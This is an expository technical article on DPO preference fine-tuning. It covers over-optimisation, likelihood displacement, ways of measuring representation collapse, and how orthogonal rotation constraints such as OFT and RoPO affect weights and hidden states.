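# Representation collapse in preference fine-tuning, and rotation constraints as a guard against over-optimisation

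## Preference fine-tuning, drift and over-optimisation

Preference fine-tuning adjusts an already trained language model so that it favours the kind of answer people like over the kind they dislike. This does much to make the model pleasant to use, but when training runs too long or changes the model too aggressively, answers grow long and repetitive, their variety shrinks, and the model gets worse at things it could do before. One explanation is *representation collapse*, in which the vectors the network uses to store and process information crowd into fewer directions. If this is the cause, one remedy is to let training rotate the network's weights but change little else about them.

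### The order of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on good example answers, so that the model responds to a request instead of merely continuing it. Preference training then uses comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a judgement by a person or another model as to which is better. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains the model on tasks, such as mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check.

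At the start of preference training developers usually make a frozen copy of the model, in most cases the SFT model. This copy is the reference model. Drift is the distance between the model in training and this copy, and one can measure it in the outputs, in the weights or in the vectors computed in between. For outputs the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

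Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the trained model's probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the reference model's. The measure is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over answers sampled from the trained model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons, which gives each answer a score $r(x,y)$. They then train the language model to maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it was trained on, and without the penalty the language model may produce only a few high-scoring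 answers.

### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

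The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, makes the probability that a judge prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards. The constant $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the probabilities of the two answers under the two models:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

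The chosen answer is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser"). The function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and logarithms are natural. Training minimises the average of $L$ over all pairs. The margin is the quantity in the large brackets.

The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalises drift from the reference model. In the RLHF objective, it is the weight of the KL penalty. In the DPO loss, it multiplies the log-ratios, so a margin of 3 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 30 when $\beta$ is 0.1 and by 300 when $\beta$ is 0.01. A small $\beta$ therefore allows, and in effect requires, more movement away from the reference model.

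The DPO loss is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but the loss contains no KL divergence and involves only two of the many answers the model could give to each prompt. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss results from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. DPO therefore gets weaker protection from the KL penalty than the derivation suggests.

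### A worked example

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives both answers a log-probability of −100 (about what a hundred tokens with a probability of 0.37 each would give). Before training, the two models agree, so the margin is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose that after training the chosen answer has a log-probability of −110 and the rejected one −140.

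| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −100 | −100 |
| Trained model | −110 | −140 |
| Log-ratio | −10 | −40 |
| Log-ratio times 0.1 | −1 | −4 |

The margin is −1 − (−4) = 3, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(3)$, about 0.049. The loss is this low even though the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to produce the chosen answer, the one people preferred. The margin and the loss would have been the same if training had raised the chosen answer's log-probability to −70 and left the rejected answer's unchanged.

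This can happen in real training runs. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers while training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with DPO. The chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly at first and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout.

*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which proposes the rotation method RoPO, argues that suppressing the rejected answer is the easier way to widen the gap because a probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a log-probability can fall without limit. Taken literally, the argument is incomplete, since a chosen answer with a log-probability of −100 is still far below the maximum of 0. But a prompt usually has many good answers, and no single long one can take much of the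 total probability without leaving less for the others.

The gradient also helps explain this. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers with respect to the model's parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$. Jian and colleagues show that, to first order, this changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$. The change is negative whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, which can happen when the two answers resemble each other. Lowering the rejected answer's log-probability then lowers the chosen answer's as well. The difference between the two log-probabilities changes in proportion to $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so a small enough step widens the gap. Jian and colleagues claim that the gap between the raw probabilities also widens, but the bound they rely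 on can fail when the two gradients point in similar directions.

When training lowers the probability of both answers in a preference pair, that probability must move to other responses. Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to compute 11 × 12, sampled 500 responses, and trained the model with DPO on five correct and five incorrect ones. They left the model's most likely response out of the training data, but its probability still rose.

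### The symptoms

Yang and colleagues attribute four symptoms to suppressing rejected answers too strongly: uncontrolled length, meaningless repetition, lower diversity and the forgetting of earlier knowledge. They reason that rejected answers are mostly ordinary, fluent text, so suppressing everything in them also suppresses much that the model needs.

Length is the easiest of the four to measure. In their experiments with Mistral-7B, average answer length grew from 790 after SFT to 1,347 after DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, and from 808 to 1,591 on the conversational test MT-Bench. Longer answers are not necessarily worse, so length is a symptom only when it keeps growing after quality has stopped improving. Over the same training, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 2.5% to 9.7%, even with a correction for length.

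On forgetting, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier studies in which DPO tended to lower performance in mathematics and reasoning. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) also found in *Sail into the Headwind* that scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped markedly after DPO in some of their set-ups.

### Over-optimisation, from reward models to DPO

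Over-optimisation means that the training objective keeps improving while what people wanted stagnates or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully for language models. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements, and optimised language models against the proxies. As the language models drifted from their starting point, the gold score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$ fitted the gold score well, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy.

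Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller distance, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty, so the penalty acted like stopping early. They caution that this finding may depend on their training settings. It still provides a test for every constraint on drift, including rotation, which is whether the constrained model does better at the same distance or has only moved less far.

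Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) to summarise Reddit posts, using three DPO-type losses and seven values of $\beta$, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the results again fitted Gao's curve. When the constraint was weak, the best model often appeared only a quarter of the way through the first epoch (one pass through the data). The smallest model over-optimised soonest. IPO, a loss that targets a fixed margin and so does not reward widening the gap indefinitely, was less prone to over-optimisation. Correcting for length did not eliminate the problem.

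They attribute this to the data, which do not determine a unique solution. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Any model that treats A and B alike minimises the loss, even if it gives nearly all its probability to C, which appears in neither vote.

The same study suggests that some falls in the likelihood of the chosen answers are harmless. If the reference model learned from those answers during SFT, they are roughly what it would itself produce, so their average likelihood has to fall as the trained model moves away from the reference. Win rates at first improved while the likelihood fell, and worsened only later.

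Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the fall in the chosen answer's probability *likelihood displacement*. They call it benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. In experiments with a single prompt and one-word answers, training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the answers that gained were other spellings of "yes". Training it to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" raised the probability of "No" and "Never", among others. In a more practical experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach refusal of unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. The single-prompt experiments show that displacement does not require limited model capacity, an SFT stage or interference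 between many training examples, which earlier authors had blamed. Razin and colleagues trace it to pairs whose two answers have similar internal vectors in the network, and removing such pairs from the data prevented the loss of refusals.

Later work has confirmed the phenomenon but done less to settle its cause. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the same Reddit summaries and used GPT-4 to compare it with the reference model. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. Of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% kept losing it in every later epoch. A modified loss that strengthens the pull towards the reference as an answer's probability falls kept the win rate near 51% throughout, although no method improved much on the starting model in this task. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes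 the same joint decline in Pythia-410M. It also describes probability concentrating on outputs the model was already confident in, which would explain lost diversity.

For explicit reward models, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use theory and experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons to study how much drift a dataset can support. They find that the attainable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Doubling the data therefore justifies only about 0.7 more units of KL divergence.

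A small distance does not guarantee a good model either. Rashidinejad and Tian construct a case with three possible answers in which a poor, rarely sampled one wins a comparison by luck. With a probability of at least about 10%, DPO then ends up well short of the best available model, regardless of $\beta$ or the size of the dataset. The case is artificial, but it shows that limiting drift does not separate good preference data from bad, even though it limits the damage bad data can do.

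### Weights, neurons and hidden states

The collapse hypothesis concerns the parameters that produce these probabilities. Most of a model's parameters are in weight matrices, which layers use to multiply their input vectors. Let $W$ be such a matrix with $d$ rows and $n$ columns. For an input vector $x$ with $d$ entries, the layer computes $n$ numbers, each the inner product of $x$ with one column. Yang and colleagues call each column a neuron. A neuron has a length and a direction, and two neurons that point the same way respond to the same inputs, which makes one of them largely redundant.

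A hidden state is the vector that a layer computes for a token. Each layer updates it, and the model computes next-token probabilities from the last one. Hidden states depend on the text, whereas weights are fixed once training ends. Evidence of crowded neurons is therefore not enough to show that hidden states are crowded, or the reverse.

Singular values describe how a matrix stretches space. The matrix turns a sphere of radius 1 into an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes. If these are 3, 2 and 0.01, the ellipsoid is almost a flat disc because the matrix nearly erases one direction.

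An orthogonal matrix $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = I$, where $R^\top$ is the transpose of $R$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying vectors by $R$ rotates or reflects them without changing their lengths or the angles between them. A rotation constraint freezes a layer's weight matrix $W$ and trains only $R$, so the layer uses $RW$. RoPO also lets training rescale each neuron.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the more common way to train a model with limited computing resources. It too freezes $W$, but it adds a correction $BA$, the product of a tall thin matrix $B$ with $r$ columns and a short wide matrix $A$ with $r$ rows. One of the two starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $r = 8$ gives 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA limits how many independent directions the change can have, but not the size of the change or the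 angles between neurons. Having few trainable parameters does not by itself prevent over-optimisation. Pipano and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments, including the one in which DPO's win rate fell to 34.7%.

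## What "collapse" means and how it is measured

Researchers use the word *collapse* for at least four things. The neurons in a layer can come to point in similar directions. Hidden states can lose variety, either because they spread over fewer directions or because they all become similar. Hidden states can also lose information that other tasks would need. Finally, a model's answers can become uniform, which many authors call mode collapse. Yang and colleagues move between these meanings. They infer neuron collapse from the weights, call the consequence "representation redundancy", and say it causes long answers that lack variety. Each step may be correct, but none follows from the one before, and each needs its own measure.

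*Neural collapse* is a different phenomenon. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a change late in the training of classifiers, in which the hidden states of examples from the same class draw together and the class averages approach an evenly spaced arrangement. Despite the name, it does not mean that neurons crowd together.

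### Crowded neurons

The usual measure of crowding comes from physics. The Thomson problem asks how electrons that repel one another settle on a sphere, and the answer is the arrangement with the lowest energy, in which they spread out as evenly as possible. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Learning towards Minimum Hyperspherical Energy*, treated the directions of neurons like these electrons. Scale each neuron $w_i$ to length 1, giving $\hat w_i = w_i/\|w_i\|$. The hyperspherical energy of the layer is then

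$$\mathrm{HE}(W) = \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{1}{\|\hat w_i - \hat w_j\|}.$$

The sum counts every pair twice, once in each order. The 2018 definition allows other powers of the distance, but Yang and colleagues use the first power, as does the earlier version of RoPO, *Orthogonal Finetuning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024).

Suppose three unit vectors lie in the plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ are $2\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, so each distance here is 1.73. The energy sums the inverse distance over all six ordered pairs, which gives 6 × 0.577 = 3.46, the lowest possible for three unit vectors in a plane. Moving the second vector to 30 degrees raises the energy to 6.05.

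| Pair | Distance | Contribution, counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0° and 30° | 0.52 | 3.86 |
| 0° and 240° | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| 30° and 240° | 1.93 | 1.04 |
| Total | | 6.05 |

The nearest pair accounts for 64% of the total energy. If its two vectors were only one degree apart, the pair would contribute 115, and if they coincided, the energy would be infinite.

In a wide layer, the nearest pairs contribute a smaller share of the energy because there are so many other pairs. Random unit vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so they are about 1.41 apart. A layer of 4,096 neurons pointing in random directions has an energy of about 11.9 million, and moving one pair to within a degree of each other adds only 113. If every pair instead had a cosine of 0.1, the energy would rise by about 5%, as much as from 5,700 near-duplicate pairs. A rise in energy can therefore come from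 a few near-duplicates or from a slight alignment across all neurons. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2019) warns that neurons in high dimensions are "trivially" diverse in this sense, and that the measure means less when a layer has fewer neurons than dimensions. Its method projects the neurons into a lower-dimensional space before computing the energy.

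Lin and colleagues also supply some of the evidence that low energy is desirable. On CIFAR-100, a set of small labelled images, networks they trained with a penalty on energy had lower energy and made fewer test errors than a network trained without one. This does not establish that a small rise in energy harms a pretrained language model.

The formula also does not detect some kinds of redundancy. Two neurons that point in opposite directions have the lowest possible energy for a pair, even though one output is the negative of the other when the neurons have equal length. Liu, Lin and colleagues therefore proposed a variant that adds a mirror image of every neuron before computing the sum, though they expect opposite pairs to be rare in high dimensions. The formula also scales every neuron to length 1, so it does not register when a neuron has shrunk almost to nothing.

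Total energy grows with the number of neurons, so layers of different widths can be compared only after dividing by the number of ordered pairs, $n(n-1)$. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) writes neurons as the rows of $W$, whereas RoPO writes them as columns, so applying one paper's formula to a matrix stored the other way measures the wrong vectors. The 2024 RoPO paper adds up the absolute change in energy across layers. A rise of 50 in one layer and a fall of 50 in another give 100, the same as two rises of 50, so the sum measures how much the arrangement of neurons changed, not whether they crowded together.

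*Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) shows that rotating all the neurons of a layer together leaves the layer's energy unchanged, because the distances between the neurons stay the same. Constant energy under a rotation constraint is therefore mathematically guaranteed and is not evidence that the model kept its abilities.

### Hidden states that spread over fewer directions

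To measure hidden states, run the model on a fixed set of texts and collect the hidden states of one layer as the rows of a matrix $H$. Subtract the average hidden state from every row. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ of the covariance matrix are the variances along its principal axes, which are perpendicular to one another, and $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ is the share of the total variance along axis $i$. Two common summaries are

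$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

Both equal $k$ when $k$ directions share the variance equally, and fall towards 1 as the variance concentrates in one direction. Some authors divide the effective rank by the number of dimensions, which gives a value between 0 and 1.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, apply the entropy formula to the singular values of the matrix of representations, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the variances. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, use the name RankMe too, but apply the formula to the variances themselves. The choice matters a great deal:

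| Variance shares | Effective rank, from variances | Effective rank, from singular values | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.85 and three of 0.05 | 1.80 | 3.14 | 1.37 |
| 0.85 and 150 of 0.001 | 3.24 | 103 | 1.38 |

The last two rows have the same dominant direction and differ only in how the remaining 15% of the variance is spread. The participation ratio hardly changes between them, but the effective rank rises, by far the most when it is computed from singular values. A reported "RankMe" value therefore means little unless the author says which version was used.

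Li, Agrawal and colleagues also report how fast the variance decays across axes. If the variance along the $i$-th axis is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, a larger $\alpha$ means faster decay, so fewer directions account for most of the total variance.

### Low rank can be useful

A low effective rank is not always a defect. Garrido and colleagues compared 110 image models, trained without labels by five methods, and found that high rank was necessary but not sufficient for good results on later tasks. On a data set of car models, the best version of one method did not have the highest rank. They advise comparing ranks only between runs of the same method.

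In language models, performance can even improve as effective rank falls. Li, Agrawal and colleagues studied checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of the OLMo and Pythia models. After an early phase of expansion, effective rank fell, and most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, came during this decline. This is only a correlation, but it shows that a fall in rank isn't always damage. A model that has learned what matters for its task may well need fewer directions to represent it. Liu, Chen and colleagues accordingly reserve the word collapse for *excessive* concentration, which they propose to detect by training the model further on a new task and seeing how well it learns.

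A direction's variance is also a poor guide to its importance. Li, Agrawal and colleagues deleted directions from the hidden states of Pythia-1B and tested the model on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 83.8% correctly with all directions, 84.9% without the ten directions of highest variance, and 22.5% with only those ten. For this test, it relied mostly on directions that contribute little to the participation ratio.

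### Hidden states that grow alike or move

The average cosine similarity measures whether hidden states point the same way. The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. For example, the four hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have an average cosine of −0.33 over all pairs. Adding 10 to the first entry of each raises the average to 0.99, although the differences between the states are unchanged and the effective rank is still 2. Centring the states, by subtracting their average, brings the cosine back to −0.33. Liu, Chen and colleagues report both centred and uncentred values, because a high uncentred value may reflect only a shared shift.

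Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the hidden states of two models, such as the reference model and the trained one, on the same tokens. For each model, subtract the average hidden state and take the inner product of every pair of tokens' hidden states. Call the results $K_{ij}$ for the first model and $L_{ij}$ for the second, where $i$ and $j$ are two tokens. The linear form of CKA is the cosine similarity of these two tables of numbers:

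$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

CKA is 1 if the two sets of hidden states differ only by a shift, a rotation and a uniform change of scale. It measures drift rather than collapse, since a low value may come from either new or lost information.

A high CKA value doesn't guarantee that the model has kept the information a task needs, either. Suppose hidden states have variance shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and training completely erases the three small directions. The CKA between the old and new states is still 0.995. If the small directions held what a task needed, as in the SciQ experiment, the model could fail the task while CKA stayed close to 1.

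All these numbers also depend on the researcher's choice of texts, layer and token positions. Li, Agrawal and colleagues use only the last token of each text, while Liu, Chen and colleagues sample tokens from the whole text.

### Lost features

In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) define a model's representations (its hidden states) as collapsed when fine-tuning on one task makes them less useful for a wide range of other tasks. They reject distance from the original hidden states as a measure, because adding a constant to every state increases the distance without destroying any information.

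They use probing instead. After fine-tuning a model on one task, they freeze it and train a single linear layer on its hidden states to perform a different task. In one experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, to judge the sentiment of sentences and then probed it on six other language tasks. If the probes do worse after one fine-tuning method than after another, the first method has preserved less information that a linear layer can use.

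Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction geometrically in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*. Hidden states keep their information when they are shifted, rotated or rescaled, but lose it when they are squeezed onto a line. They also distinguish collapse from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model gets worse at an earlier task. A model can forget a task while its hidden states still contain everything the task requires, for example because a later layer no longer uses them properly.

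Probing comes closer than rank or cosine similarity to measuring what people care about, but it needs labelled data and its results hold only for the tasks tested. A linear probe can also miss information stored nonlinearly, or detect information the model never uses.

### From weights to hidden states

A layer's outputs depend on the directions of its neurons relative to its inputs, which the angles among the neurons do not determine. Suppose a layer has the neurons (1, 0) and (0, 1), followed by a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both neurons by 180 degrees gives (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The neurons are still at right angles and their energy is the same, but both inputs now produce (0, 0), so no later layer can produce different outputs for them.

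Such a complete loss is unlikely in a real language model, because the model adds each layer's output to what earlier layers computed and usually uses a smoother function than this one. Rescaling, which RoPO also permits, can do similar damage more gradually. If two outputs vary equally and training shrinks one neuron to a hundredth of its length, their shares of the variance go from 0.5 each to 0.9999 and 0.0001. The effective rank falls from 2 to 1.001, but the energy does not change.

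Crowded neurons do not prove that hidden states have collapsed. Two neurons whose weight vectors are 10 degrees apart give similar outputs, but a later layer can still recover both coordinates of a two-dimensional input from them, though the recovery is more sensitive to noise.

### Uniform outputs

Output collapse also takes more than one form. A single answer can repeat itself, which researchers detect by counting recurring sequences of words. Or a model can give nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, even if that answer is well written and contains no repetition. Detecting this requires several samples for each prompt.

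For problems with checkable answers, one indirect measure of variety is pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, and another always solves one and never the other. The second model has the higher average pass@1, at 50% compared with 30%, but at pass@16 the first reaches 99.7% and the second stays at 50%. Pass@$k$ increases with variety that helps a model find a correct answer, but it doesn't measure variety among wrong answers or in the wording of right ones.

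Outputs can collapse even when centred measures of hidden states, such as effective rank and CKA, do not change. These measures subtract the average hidden state, so they cannot detect a shift that adds the same vector $b$ to every hidden state during training. The output layer multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix $U$ to score every token in the vocabulary, so the shift changes the scores at every position by $Ub$. A token whose score rises far enough will have the highest score at every position. A new probe could be trained to compensate for the shift, but the model's own output layer does not automatically do so.

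In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found this kind of collapse in models trained with a preference loss that averages log-probabilities per token and has no reference model. One Llama-2-7B model ranked the best answer first in 99.5% of unseen lists, yet almost all its own answers degenerated into repetitions of the fragment "textt". Adding only the learned shift to the original model's hidden states reproduced the collapse, but adding random vectors of the same length did not. Standard DPO also produced a shared shift, but it never caused this collapse in their experiments.

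## Theory: what a rotation of the weights preserves and what it leaves free

RoPO takes its rotation constraint from orthogonal finetuning (OFT), which Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Controlling Text-to-Image Diffusion by Orthogonal Finetuning*. They hypothesised that a good fine-tuned model differs as little as possible from the pretrained one in hyperspherical energy, which a rotation leaves unchanged. They did not try to lower the energy, because rearranging the neurons might destroy what the model learned in pretraining.

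### Why lengths and angles stay fixed

Let the neurons be the columns of $W$, and let $R$ be an orthogonal matrix. The Gram matrix $W^\top W$ is the table of inner products between neurons. Its diagonal holds their squared lengths, and the entry for neurons $i$ and $j$ is $\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|\cos\theta_{ij}$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between them. After the rotation, the table is

$$(RW)^\top (RW) = W^\top R^\top R\, W = W^\top W.$$

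The neurons (1, 0) and (1, 1), for example, have squared lengths 1 and 2 and an inner product of 1. A quarter turn takes them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and all three numbers stay the same.

Anything that depends only on this table also stays the same. This includes the hyperspherical energy, which is computed from the distances $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta_{ij}}$ between normalised neurons, and the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$.

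Conversely, if two matrices of the same size have the same Gram matrix, one is an orthogonal matrix times the other. For this reason, *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes OFT as preserving a complete invariant. A rotation constraint is therefore equivalent to requiring every neuron to keep its length and every pair of neurons to keep the angle between them. Keeping the energy constant is a far weaker requirement, because energy is one number and a layer of 4,096 neurons has over eight million pairwise angles. One pair can move together while another moves apart, leaving the total unchanged.

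### Multiplying on the other side, and rescaling

An orthogonal matrix $P$ on the right of $W$ has a different effect:

$$(WP)^\top (WP) = P^\top (W^\top W) P.$$

Multiplying $W$ on the right by a rotation $P$ preserves the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix, and therefore the singular values of $W$. The Gram matrix changes because each column of $WP$ is a mixture of the old neurons. Take the perpendicular neurons $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 0.1)$. A 45-degree rotation can replace them with $(w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which are only 11.4 degrees apart. The singular values are still 1 and 0.1, but the energy rises from 1.41 to 10.05.

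A rotation preserves the angles between neurons if it multiplies the weight matrix on the left when the neurons are stored as columns, or on the right when they are stored as rows. *Amortizing Exact Orthogonality* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rows and therefore multiplies on the right. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, the version of OFT in Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, PEFT, applied the rotation on the output side up to release 0.13. Runs with those releases preserved the singular values but not, in general, the angles between neurons.

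A variant of OFT also learns a positive scale $s_i$ for each neuron, so the layer uses $RWD$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of these scales. This preserves the angles between neurons but changes their lengths, and therefore the singular values. For example, scaling two perpendicular neurons of length 1 by 3 and 1 changes the singular values from 1 and 1 to 3 and 1. The conference version of the OFT paper printed the formula as $DRW$, which would stretch the coordinates of every neuron and change the angles. Qiu and colleagues later corrected it and noted that their code had been right. Because of its rescaling, RoPO's constraint preserves angles and energy but not the singular values.

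| Layer uses | Neuron lengths | Angles and energy | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $RW$ | fixed | fixed | fixed |
| $WP$ or $RWP$ | free | free | fixed |
| $RWD$ | free | fixed | free |

### A rotation of the layer's input

For an input $x$, the original layer computes $W^\top x$. The rotated layer computes

$$(RW)^\top x = W^\top (R^\top x).$$

Rotating the weights gives the same output as leaving them alone and rotating the input in the opposite direction. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* to reduce the computation OFT needs, since rotating one vector takes far less work than rotating a whole matrix. They report training up to ten times faster than with the original method.

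The identity also shows that a rotation changes only which input maps to which output. When $x$ runs over all vectors of length 1, so does $R^\top x$, and the outputs therefore form the same ellipsoid as before. If a layer's inputs varied equally in all directions, the spread of its outputs would not change.

Real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose a layer has two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 10), and the two input coordinates vary independently with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Both outputs then have a standard deviation of 1, and their effective rank, computed from variances, is 2. Rotating both neurons by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−10, 0), changes the outputs' standard deviations to 0.1 and 10 and reduces the effective rank to 1.001. The hidden states have collapsed almost onto a line, although the rotation preserved the neurons' lengths, the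 angle between them and the singular values of the weight matrix.

Multiplying $W$ on the right by a rotation $P$ rotates the outputs, since $(WP)^\top x = P^\top(W^\top x)$. This leaves their effective rank unchanged until the next nonlinear step. Different operations therefore preserve the neurons' arrangement and the spread of the hidden states they produce.

### How far a rotation can move a model

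The matrix $R = -I$ multiplies every vector by −1. It is orthogonal, and in an even number of dimensions its determinant is 1, so it is a proper rotation. It preserves the Gram matrix but reverses the sign of every output of the layer, since $(-W)^\top x = -W^\top x$. Applied to a model's output layer, it would reverse the sign of every token's score, making the most likely next token the least likely. In a hidden layer, the effect depends on how later layers use the reversed signal. A rotation constraint by itself therefore gives no useful limit on the KL divergence from the reference model or on the drift of later hidden states.

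It does set a ceiling on drift in the weights. If $R$ turns every plane by the same angle $\theta$, each neuron moves by $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times its length, so

$$\|RW - W\|_F = 2\sin(\theta/2)\,\|W\|_F,$$

where $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

| Angle in every plane | Distance moved, as a share of the norm of $W$ |
|---|---|
| 1° | 1.7% |
| 10° | 17.4% |
| 60° | 100% |
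| 90° | 141% |
| 180° | 200% |

A rotation can move $W$ by a distance of at most twice its norm, and $-I$ reaches this maximum. When the rotation turns different planes by different angles, the distance also depends on how much of each neuron lies in each plane.

The distance the weights move does not reliably indicate how much the outputs change either. Attention, the part of a language model that lets tokens use information from one another, scores a pair of tokens by the inner product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector, which come from two different weight matrices. If the layer adds no constant terms, multiplying both matrices by −1 leaves every score unchanged because the two signs cancel. The model behaves exactly as before, even though both matrices have moved as far as a rotation can take them.

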